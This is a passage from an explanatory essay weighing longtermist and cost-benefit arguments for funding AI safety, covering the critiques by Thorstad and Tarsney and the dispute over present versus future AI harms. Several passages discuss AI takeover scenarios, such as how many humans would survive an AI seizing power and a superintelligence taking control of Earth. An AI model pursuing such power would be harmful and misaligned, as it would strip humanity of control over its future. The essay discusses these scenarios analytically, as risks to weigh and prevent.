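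They then propose a set of measures that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk for that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value the deaths prevented using the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used that figure in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

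Shulman and Thornley start with the lowest value:

American lives saved = 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500

value of those lives = 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

The first line uses 0.055% because a catastrophe that killed five billion of the world's nine billion people would kill five-ninths of Americans. They assume the benefit comes only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive, so the measures would be worth buying even if the government ignored foreigners and future generations. With assumptions they consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

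The 0.1-percentage-point reduction is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours in 2025, and find it plausible that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. Most of the money would go to pandemic prevention, with at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They don't estimate how much the AI spending alone would achieve. On their cautious assumptions, it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

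### The cost of saving a life

Suppose a $10 billion programme lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. This is the same return that Greaves and MacAskill assumed, since they expected $1 billion to achieve 0.001 points. With 8.2 billion people alive:

expected lives saved = 0.01% × 8.2 billion = 820,000

cost per life = $10 billion / 820,000 ≈ $12,200

That is about a thousandth of the $11.8 million that the Department of Transportation would pay to prevent one death. Even if the United States paid the whole cost and counted only its own citizens, it would save 33,000 lives in expectation, at about $300,000 each.

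The AI programme has to do much better to compete with charities. At $4,000 per life, bednets save three times as many people for the same money. A donor who cares only about saving present lives should therefore choose bednets unless the programme lowers the risk by more than 0.03 percentage points. Bednets also save mainly young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so the programme might need to lower the risk even further.

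If we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the same programme saves a trillion expected lives at one cent each, and AI safety saves 400,000 times as many expected lives per dollar as bednets. Counting future people changes the donor's choice, but the government already had enough reason to fund the programme.

The next table keeps the cost at $10 billion and changes only the reduction in risk.

| Reduction in extinction risk (points) | Present lives saved | Cost per present life | Future lives saved | Cost per future life |
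|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 million | $1,220 | 10 trillion | $0.001 |
| 0.01 | 820,000 | $12,200 | 1 trillion | $0.01 |
| 0.001 | 82,000 | $122,000 | 100 billion | $0.10 |
| 0.00001 | 820 | $12.2 million | 1 billion | $10 |
| 0.000000025 | 2 | $4.9 billion | 2.5 million | $4,000 |
| 0 | none | no limit | none | no limit |

Nobody has measured how much any programme reduces the risk of extinction, and both estimates of the cost per life saved depend on it. If the programme reduces the risk by only a tenth as much as its supporters expect, saving a life costs ten times as much under either calculation. The longtermist calculation leaves far more room for error, since the programme would still save lives at the same cost as bednets if it had only a 1 in 4 billion chance of preventing extinction.

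That room for error doesn't help if the programme raises the risk by bringing powerful AI forward. An increase of 0.01 percentage points would mean an expected loss of 820,000 present lives and a trillion future ones. Counting future people makes both good and bad projects matter more, but researchers still have to work out which projects reduce the risk.

### How much more would a longtermist spend?

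By the Department of Transportation's figure, the United States should pay up to about $390 billion for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, since that would save 33,000 of its citizens. A longtermist who counted 10¹⁶ future lives, at only $4,000 each, would pay up to $4,000 trillion, more than 30 times what the world produces in a year.

Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that followed it might pay researchers to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care, parks and sport. Voters would reject such a government, so Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to support cost-benefit analysis instead, and to commit to not pushing governments beyond it.

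Greaves and MacAskill's claims are about today's world, where AI safety gets very little money. They are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best work for the long term.

Economists can reach high figures too. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a hypothetical planner would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on one of the lowest estimates of that risk. But the planner pays forever, so the model is not limited to people alive today. The model also assumes that the money buys complete safety, so it doesn't estimate what real safety research could achieve.

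Shulman and Thornley expect the extra longtermist spending to add little safety. Spending based on cost-benefit analysis would already cover the best measures, and measures often make each other less useful. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak destroys humanity's future. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would reduce it by 0.5 percentage points, and so would an early-warning system that halves the second. But once the early-warning system is in place, safer laboratories would reduce the total risk by only 0.25 points.

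This argument is less convincing for AI, where the most effective measure could also require one of the largest sacrifices. In Gan's model of an AI race, limiting speed reduced the risk far more than requiring companies to spend more on safety. If the risk were high enough, people alive today would probably accept a delay too. If it were lower, a longtermist would still want the delay, but people alive today might lose more by waiting for new medicines than they gained in safety. Bostrom examined this trade-off in 2026.

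The two arguments also lead to different conclusions about projects that do little for people alive now. For example, a refuge where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone alive today, but it could preserve humanity's whole future. Shulman and Thornley would let governments build refuges if citizens were willing to pay for them out of concern for future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year.

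People may be open to arguments about the far future. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity. The figure rose to 50% when researchers prompted respondents to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers asked them to imagine a much better future. Such arguments might also win more public support than cost-benefit analysis, which many voters find dull or cold.

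The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. For someone who counts only present lives, the first war is nearly as bad as the second. Whether funders count future lives therefore affects how much of a fixed budget goes to AI. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war ends humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. Longtermists would probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to AI and pandemics as a result.

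### Extinction or a bad future that lasts

Humanity could also survive and still lose most of what it might have achieved. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom therefore counted three kinds of existential catastrophe besides extinction. Humanity might never develop advanced technology, might develop it in a way that leaves the future permanently and badly flawed, or might use it well at first but ruin its prospects later. He considered all three comparable in seriousness to extinction.

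Someone who counts only present lives would rank outcomes differently from a longtermist. On the first view, a dictatorship that lasts a million years is no worse than one that ends when the last person now alive has died. To a longtermist, nearly all of the harm from the million-year dictatorship comes after that point.

Longtermists can compare extinction with a bad future by splitting the value of the future into two parts:

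expected value = chance of survival × quality of the future if humanity survives

Suppose the chance of survival is 90%, and the future would then be 30% as good as the best one possible. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 to the future's expected value. Raising the quality by one percentage point adds 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, three times as much. If the future would instead be 90% as good as the best one possible, the two improvements are worth the same. This calculation leaves out which improvement would be easier to achieve.

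The essays in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) are about improving the quality of the future. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), Hutchinson asks why so many longtermists now share this interest. In the discussion of her post, Rafael Ruiz explained the essays' idea by contrasting "easygoing" and "fussy" views of what makes a future good. On an easygoing view, good human lives are enough, so survival brings most of the value. On a fussy view, humanity could survive and still miss most of the possible value, for example by treating conscious AI systems badly or dividing the resources of space unwisely.

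Hutchinson, a longtermist herself, looked for changes in the world that could explain the shift. One is that alignment seems more promising than it did ten years ago, because AI systems can often work out what people want from a short, vague request. Another is that AI has improved steadily and fairly fast. This gives some people time to plan how they would use superintelligence to take power, but may not give governments enough time to prevent it. She also thinks the US government is unusually hostile to AI safety laws and has less respect for the separation of powers.

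She suspects some of the shift is less justified. The turnover on OpenAI's board made the danger of powerful people more vivid, even to those who already knew about it. AI safety has also attracted many people who don't care about the very distant future and find a power grab more plausible than extinction. Longtermists who work with them have a reason to talk more about power grabs. Another participant suggested that people who worry mainly about extinction may have stopped calling themselves longtermists.

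Hutchinson now gives somewhat more weight to other dangers, but she is still unsure. Dictatorships and political reforms usually fade, while extinction is permanent. Ben Millwood answered that preventing extinction this decade has a lasting effect only if the danger later falls to almost nothing. If humanity dies out 50 years later, the gain is 50 years. People who expect the danger to fall often point to space settlement, but he thought settlement might preserve the settlers' ideas and institutions just as well as their species.

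MacAskill replied that he puts the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at below 1%, and the chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at over 50%. The first estimate is so low because he expects that an AI that took power would settle space itself, and he thinks another technologically capable species would probably evolve if a pandemic killed everyone. In 2013, Bostrom was much less confident that such a species would evolve, and warned that it might lack the qualities we value.

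MacAskill also reported a survey he ran in February 2026 at a meeting on existential security. He asked where a highly capable person should work, and the 16 respondents ranked the use of AI to concentrate human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. The question also favours neglected problems, and he estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of power. Respondents could therefore rank power concentration above misaligned AI without thinking it more dangerous.

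The argument from present lives depends partly on how many people would survive an AI takeover. MacAskill thinks there is a better than even chance, perhaps 80%, that humans would survive past 2100 even if AI took power from them. Keeping some people alive would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so AI systems would need only a slight reason to do it. Another participant thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result. A third expected a takeover to kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%.

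Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts every AI catastrophe in Ord's 10% as killing at least five billion people, although his definition also covers disasters that most people survive. Suppose that only one AI catastrophe in five killed everyone and the rest killed nobody. A $10 billion programme that made AI catastrophes 0.01 percentage points less likely would then save 164,000 present lives, at about $61,000 each. A government should still pay for it, but bednets would save about 15 times as many people for the same money. A stronger case based on present lives would have to include the value of not being ruled by an AI or a dictator, which the official figures for preventing deaths leave out.

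## What are the strongest objections to longtermist reasoning about AI?

Counting 10¹⁶ future lives made a $10 billion AI safety programme look 400,000 times as cost-effective as bednets. Critics object that if the risk of extinction is high, most of those people will probably never live, and that we may be unable to tell whether today's work helps or harms them. They also argue that the calculation may give too much weight to tiny chances of enormous benefits, and that people who never exist may lose nothing by not existing. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) collects papers by supporters and critics, and some of the objections come from philosophers who defend longtermism.

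### If the risk is high, the future is probably short

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that longtermists weaken their own case when they claim that the risk of extinction is high. His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so:

expected value of the future = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

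At a risk of 20% per century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, the future is worth only 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and doesn't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones. The gain is therefore:

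f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but survival is then worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only v.

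That could still be a lot. Suppose v is ten billion lives of 100 years each. If the $10 billion programme lowers a 20% risk by 0.01 percentage points, it adds 0.0005v, or five million lives, at $2,000 each. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so AI safety is still more cost-effective, but only by a factor of two. Bednets would be more cost-effective if the programme worked less than half as well as its supporters expect. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also argues that correcting common errors makes the value of this work much lower than the leading estimates.

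Thorstad then changes the model in ways that favour longtermists. If safety work could halve the risk in every future century, it would add 5v. If later centuries were worth more because more people lived in them, with values of v, 2v, 3v and so on, halving this century's risk would add 2.5v. If value instead grew with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space in all directions, the same reduction would add far more, about 300v. But that growth would have to start soon, since at a risk of 20% per century humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving the next thousand years. Thorstad also notes that the best population models project that the number of people will shrink. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that standard population models don't make reducing extinction risk uniquely cost-effective.

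### What if the dangerous period ends?

Longtermists can reply that humanity is going through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". On this view, the risk is high now because we haven't learned to control our powerful technologies, and it will fall sharply once we do. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, surviving this century is worth about 1,000v. Halving this century's risk then adds 10% of 1,000v, or 100v, which is 200 times as much as before.

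The table uses Thorstad's formula to show what halving this century's risk would be worth if the risk stayed at 20% for different lengths of time.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10v | 8v | 4v | 1.8v | 0.6v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 100v | 80v | 41v | 14v | 1.9v | 0.5v |
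| 0.01% | 1,000v | 800v | 410v | 135v | 15v | 0.5v |

Surviving this century achieves little if 49 equally dangerous ones follow. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

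Aligning AI this century wouldn't end the danger. Longtermists blame most of today's risk on new technology, and advanced AI would probably invent more of it, faster. A terrorist might get an obedient AI system to design a virus, or a careless company might build a misaligned system 80 years after everyone else had learned to avoid building one. The gain of 100v depends on a risk of only 0.1% per century, at which humanity would last a thousand centuries on average. Longtermists therefore need to argue that safe AI would protect people from nearly everything that came later, including other AI.

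One argument, which Thorstad attributes to Bostrom, is that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage all such risks. Thorstad sets it aside because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. That leaves a large gap in his case as it applies to AI, since anyone who expects superintelligence this century would probably turn to this argument first. But an entity powerful enough to prevent every later catastrophe could also make a bad future permanent, which is one of the outcomes longtermists most want to avoid.

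Thorstad examines three other reasons to expect the risk to fall. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting in a more united way. Thorstad replies that a country with 5% of the world's people would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction if it cared equally about everyone. He thinks the risk would have to fall by far more than this could explain.

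He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, while most of the risk from AI and engineered viruses comes from technology, which safety work also needs. Some safety technology is itself dangerous. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Countries may also spend too little on safety, because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations.

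The third reason is that people on other planets could survive a disaster on Earth. This would help with asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to take control of Earth.

These doubts are good reasons not to assume that the risk will fall, but longtermists don't need to be confident that it will. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk drops to 0.1% after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20%. Halving this century's risk is then worth about 5.5v, 11 times as much as in the simple model. Even a 0.5% chance of that drop would double the original value. To keep the value near 0.5v, Thorstad would have to show that a lasting fall is very unlikely, but he argues only that nobody has made a good case for it.

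If he is right that the risk will stay high, AI safety would have to compete with other good causes on its benefits over the next few centuries. Longtermists would also have reason to support different AI projects. In the simple model, a 1% chance of bringing later risk down to 0.1% per century is worth about 8v, 16 times as much as halving this century's risk. Using AI to make later centuries safer would therefore matter more than surviving its arrival, but nobody knows how to use AI that way.

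### Can anyone predict the long-run effects?

Hilary Greaves, who later co-wrote the best-known defence of longtermism, described a serious difficulty for it in *Cluelessness* (2016). Nobody can predict most of the consequences of an action. Suppose a driver stops to let someone cross the road. The delay changes when several people get home, which can change when they conceive a child and so which child they have. One of that child's descendants might start or prevent a war.

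Greaves thinks this simple kind of cluelessness is harmless because the driver has no more reason to expect an extra war than an extra peace, so the two possibilities cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes this, arguing that she can't separate the simple cases from the complex ones and that the problem is worse than she believes.

In the complex cases, there are good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Safety research is an example, since a project that makes AI safer may also bring it sooner. These two effects don't cancel out as the driver's do, because each has a known cause and either could easily be stronger. Christiano and Soares both know this field well but disagree about how much acceleration is worth accepting.

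Funding bednets instead raises the same problem, because saving children's lives changes the size of later populations, with good or bad effects that could last for centuries. In lecture slides, Greaves points out that the problem is just as bad for other plausible moral theories, since they all give some weight to consequences.

*Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism*, a forum post, replies that longtermists don't have to forecast the far future. They try to steer the world towards or away from persistent states such as extinction, some of which could begin soon. If humanity dies out in 2050, it will still be extinct in the year 50,000, and we can know this without predicting anything else about that year. This is a good answer to doubts about how long an effect lasts, but we still have to work out whether a particular project makes extinction more or less likely.

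In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calculates how long an effect has to last for the longtermist argument to work. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life in total. Work on existential risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 1 in 50 trillion. He deliberately set this figure far too low, assuming that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for a thousand years, they would raise the chance by just one percentage point.

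Later events can cancel the effect. Another catastrophe might kill everyone anyway, or a new intelligent species might evolve and take humanity's place. If such events happen at a yearly rate k, the chance that the effect remains after t years is e^(−kt), and the effect lasts 1/k years on average.

If people stay on Earth and enjoy a total of six billion healthy years of life each year, the work on existential risk adds 6 billion ÷ 50 trillion, or 0.00012 healthy years, for each year that its effect lasts. The effect would have to last about 83 million years to match the 10,000 healthy years from public health. If people instead start settling other star systems in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light, the effect has to last only about 7,400 years, because the number of people who benefit keeps growing. The table shows the good done by the work on existential risk as a multiple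 of the good done by public health.

| Yearly chance that something cancels the effect | If humanity settles space | If humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |

Thorstad's 20% per century is about 1 in 450 per year, and at that rate the longtermist option would lose by a wide margin in both columns. But the results depend heavily on how much the money reduces the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies that spending $1 million on AI safety lowers the risk by about 1 in 100 million, 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. On that estimate, if the rest of the millennium were otherwise safe, the effect would have to last only about 170 years on average for the longtermist option to win, even if everyone stayed on Earth.

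Tarsney doesn't think we should pick one row of the table. Suppose we give space settlement a 1 in 1,000 chance and, if it happens, give a yearly rate of 1 in a million or lower the same chance. Together these make a one-in-a-million chance of the 47 million in the table, so work on existential risk still does about 47 times as much expected good as public health.

If effects fade quickly, longtermists should prefer preventing extinction to improving institutions or social values, since Tarsney expects later generations to undo such improvements more easily than they could undo the prevention of extinction. The exception would be values that AI made permanent. Complex cluelessness would change more, because it would remove the longtermist reason for any project whose overall effect on the risk is in dispute, such as founding another "safety-first" company or training a stronger model in order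 to study it. A test that catches models lying without making them more capable would be easier to defend.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a billion trillion people. You put the chance that this is true at one in a trillion. Multiplying the two numbers gives a billion expected lives, so by ordinary expected-value reasoning you should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* to let tiny chances of vast benefits decide what you do, and many see it as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

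To measure how much a ranking depends on improbable results, Tarsney proposes leaving out the best and worst possible results of each option, up to some small probability, and checking whether the ranking changes. In his comparison, leaving out results with a probability of about one in a billion billion could make public health the better choice. With more optimistic assumptions about safety work and space settlement, one might have to leave out results with a probability of one in 100 million or more to change the ranking.

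Ignoring small chances leads to problems too. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain, and someone offers you a 99% chance of saving a million instead. You would probably accept. Each further offer reduces your chance to 99% of what it was and multiplies the number of people by 1,000. After 2,000 offers, your chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 500 million. If that is unacceptable, you should have refused one of the offers, even though each lowered your chance only slightly for a benefit 1,000 times as large. Tarsney notes that philosophers have not agreed on how to change expected-value reasoning to avoid fanaticism.

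People who work on AI risk reply more directly that they don't think the risk is tiny. Ord put it at 10% over a century, and Redwood Research has suggested a 10% or 20% chance of AI takeover each year. But the probability that a donation prevents the catastrophe is much smaller than the probability of the catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a $100 donation reduces the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, the same as the chance that the stranger is telling the truth.

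It may be better to consider the programme as a whole. At the same rate, $10 billion reduces the risk by 1 in 10,000, and a government that ignored chances of that size would have to stop regulating many ordinary dangers. If 100 million people could each give $100 but declined because their own contribution seemed too small, that reduction would be lost.

The argument also works without an astronomical benefit. We can leave out space settlement and conscious computers, and assume that ten billion people are born each century and that the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one. The expected future is then about 10¹³ lives, and AI safety would save 400 times as many people per dollar as bednets. If we judge the programme as a whole, this version doesn't depend on one-in-a-trillion chances, but it does depend on the fall in risk that Thorstad questions.

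Tarsney's theory sometimes permits people to ignore small chances. How small the chances must be depends partly on how uncertain people are about everything else of value in the world. He concludes that even someone who rejects fanaticism probably has to put existential risk first when doing so offers the most expected value. However, he considers the case borderline, and other reasonable estimates could reverse his conclusion.

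If the objection succeeded, arguments that rely on 10⁵² computer minds would no longer justify spending on AI. Funders would have less reason to back a strange theory of alignment with a one-in-a-billion chance of mattering, and more reason to back large programmes with a realistic chance of preventing a disaster. AI might even become a higher priority relative to other longtermist causes. Almost nobody thinks a large asteroid has a 10% chance of destroying humanity this century, so the case for preventing an impact depends more on small probabilities.

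### People who may never exist

On a person-affecting view, extinction does no harm to the trillions who would have lived afterwards, just as a couple who decide not to have children do not harm the children they would have had. The longtermist calculation should therefore give no weight to the loss of those future lives, which is its largest term.

The person-affecting view has a problem when a decision changes who will be born. Suppose a government uses up its resources now and leaves people in 200 years much poorer. Its policy also changes where people work and whom they marry, so nearly everyone alive in 200 years would not have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that the policy did nothing wrong to them.

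Suffering raises another difficulty for person-affecting views. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would live in constant agony, so future misery seems to count. But if future happiness doesn't, almost any long future looks bad, because some people in it will have terrible lives. Extinction could then look like an improvement, which few people who hold these views want to accept.

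The view can also make it hard to rank outcomes consistently. Compare having no child, having a child who lives happily to 50, and having the same child live happily to 80. If adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, the second and third outcomes are each exactly as good as the first. They should then be as good as each other, but the third is clearly better for the child. Defenders can answer that creating a happy person makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. They then have to explain how to choose between options that can't be ranked.

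In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson considers critics who would reject longtermism on moral grounds even if we had good ways to help vast numbers of future people. He derives several results showing that their position has severe theoretical problems, which he suspects are worse than accepting longtermism. He thinks critics would do better to argue about the facts, as Thorstad does when he asks how long humanity is likely to last.

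Longtermists can also appeal to moral uncertainty. Suppose you are 99% sure that failing to create people does no harm. On Bostrom's figures, the $10 billion programme would save a trillion future lives. Weighted by your remaining 1% doubt, these count as ten billion lives, about 12,000 times the 820,000 present lives the programme would save. Tarsney describes this kind of reasoning but notes that philosophers disagree about whether to treat doubts about morality like doubts about facts. The reasoning also lets a theory you almost entirely reject decide what you do, simply because more would be at stake if it were true.

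Some moral objections don't depend on person-affecting views. In her chapter of the 2025 collection, Charlotte Unruh argues against a moral duty to make the future go best, and someone could agree with her and still think that a larger future would be better. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, also lists work on whether longtermism holds for people who dislike risk or who care about equality or average well-being.

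If person-affecting views are right, the case for AI safety rests on the lives of people alive today. That is still enough to justify government action, but a donor could save more lives by funding bednets. On a view that counts future misery but not the absence of future happiness, preventing painless extinction would matter less than preventing AI from creating a cruel and lasting dictatorship or vast numbers of suffering digital minds.

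## Does concern about future catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Researchers who study the harm AI already does, including Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, think talk of extinction makes it harder to get anyone to deal with that harm. In an article for Scientific American, Hanna and Bender listed examples: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that underpays workers. People who worry about extinction often reply that concern about one danger of AI makes the public more alert to the rest.

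### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute wanted every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. By early May the letter had over 27,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It raised the prospect of propaganda and lost jobs, but also of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

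The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in its first footnote. Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues had written that 2021 paper about large language models. They replied to the letter in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They accepted some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and blamed "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs.

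The four wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. That is too strong, since the institute had asked for watermarks, audits and legal liability. But it had mostly presented the harms as questions about what might happen next, and it hadn't mentioned the workers or artists. The same day, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) denied that the institute was unconcerned about present harms. It named discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage, among others, and pointed to the institute's support for the European Union's AI Act.

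Another warning, published in May, said in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, sorted the objections to both texts. Critics called the risks speculative, accused the signatories of trying to avoid regulation, and said the warnings fed hype and drew attention away from real harms. Some also objected to the beliefs behind the warnings. Someone could accept one of these criticisms and reject the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

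### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called the May statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. Sætra and Danaher explain that a company might want this because it can avoid new laws by looking responsible enough to regulate itself, and signing a warning about a distant danger is an easy way to look responsible.

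Müller and Spielkamp work with AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they argue that worrying about superintelligence costs a company nothing in the near term, while a law against discriminatory software might cost it money. If superintelligence stays under control, they say, investors lose nothing, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter.

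This fits the May statement, which committed its signatories to nothing in particular, better than the pause letter. The letter asked companies to stop training their most valuable products, submit to outside audits and accept liability for harm. A company that wanted to avoid outside interference would be very unlikely to propose those measures. Precautions against dangerous capabilities can also disrupt a company's work immediately, as OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model did.

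Even where critics are right about companies' motives, we can't infer from those motives how large the risk is. A sugar company may be glad when newspapers write about the dangers of fat, but we would still have to study fat to find out whether those dangers are real. The criticism is more useful to a government deciding whose advice to take. If the only experts at a meeting work for companies that would rather discuss 2040 than this year's products, the government should invite people from outside those companies.

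### Are the dangers too speculative?

In the best-known dismissal of concern about future AI catastrophe, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues at length against two publications from that year, "AI 2027" and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". He says both depend on a chain of claims: that AI will rapidly improve itself, that this will produce superintelligence, and that the superintelligence will have lethally wrong goals.

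Several claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them, but the danger they describe can still matter. Suppose a sceptic gives the first claim a 20% chance, and each later one a 20% chance if the one before it is true. The chance that all three are true is 0.8%, which is about 66 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion. To dismiss the danger, the sceptic has to give at least one claim a probability close to zero, and the number of claims isn't by itself a reason to do that.

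Müller and Spielkamp object to this kind of calculation because they think the decimal points make guesses look like measurements. We know the odds of a coin toss from repeated trials, but we have no such trials for civilisations building superintelligence. The usual figures come from polls of AI researchers' opinions. In one such survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

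Müller and Spielkamp are right that these figures deserve less confidence than the odds of a coin toss. But a government that refuses to guess still has to decide what to spend, and spending nothing treats the chance as roughly zero. Müller and Spielkamp also estimate likelihoods themselves. They argue that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which would then fail to cooperate, leaving humanity unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they admit that more empirical research is needed to show that people are biased against such complicated paths. If misaligned AI is too speculative to plan for, then so is this path, but if both deserve attention, they have given people who fear catastrophe a good reason to care about human rights.

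Sætra and Danaher would rather treat extinction like any other risk a company manages. Managers place each risk on a grid by its likelihood and the damage it would do, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. As a rough illustration, Sætra and Danaher rate runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and biased systems as extremely high likelihood and lower impact. A chemical company can clean up its spills this year while planning for the day its whole business becomes unsustainable, and the planning wouldn't be seen as a distraction from the cleanup.

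The grid won't do much to resolve disagreements between people who place extinction in different parts of it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe this disagreement as arguably one of the root differences between the two groups. People who work on alignment generally expect that somebody will eventually be able to build an AI that nobody can control. Many of their critics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if it is possible at all. Someone who holds the critics' view would consider even one hearing on the subject a waste of time.

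### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the beliefs themselves. In 2023 they coined the term TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hope to enhance human beings, expect superintelligence to transform the world, want civilisation to spread through space, or try to do good by careful calculation. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres wanted to explain how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. They argue that the values behind that goal go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.

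On this account, the people who promise utopia through AI and those who warn of apocalypse belong to the same tradition. Both treat superintelligence as the most important event in history and overlook the people whom today's systems harm. The philosopher Alice Crary also criticises longtermism as an ideology, arguing that it distracts from the political and economic arrangements behind much of today's suffering.

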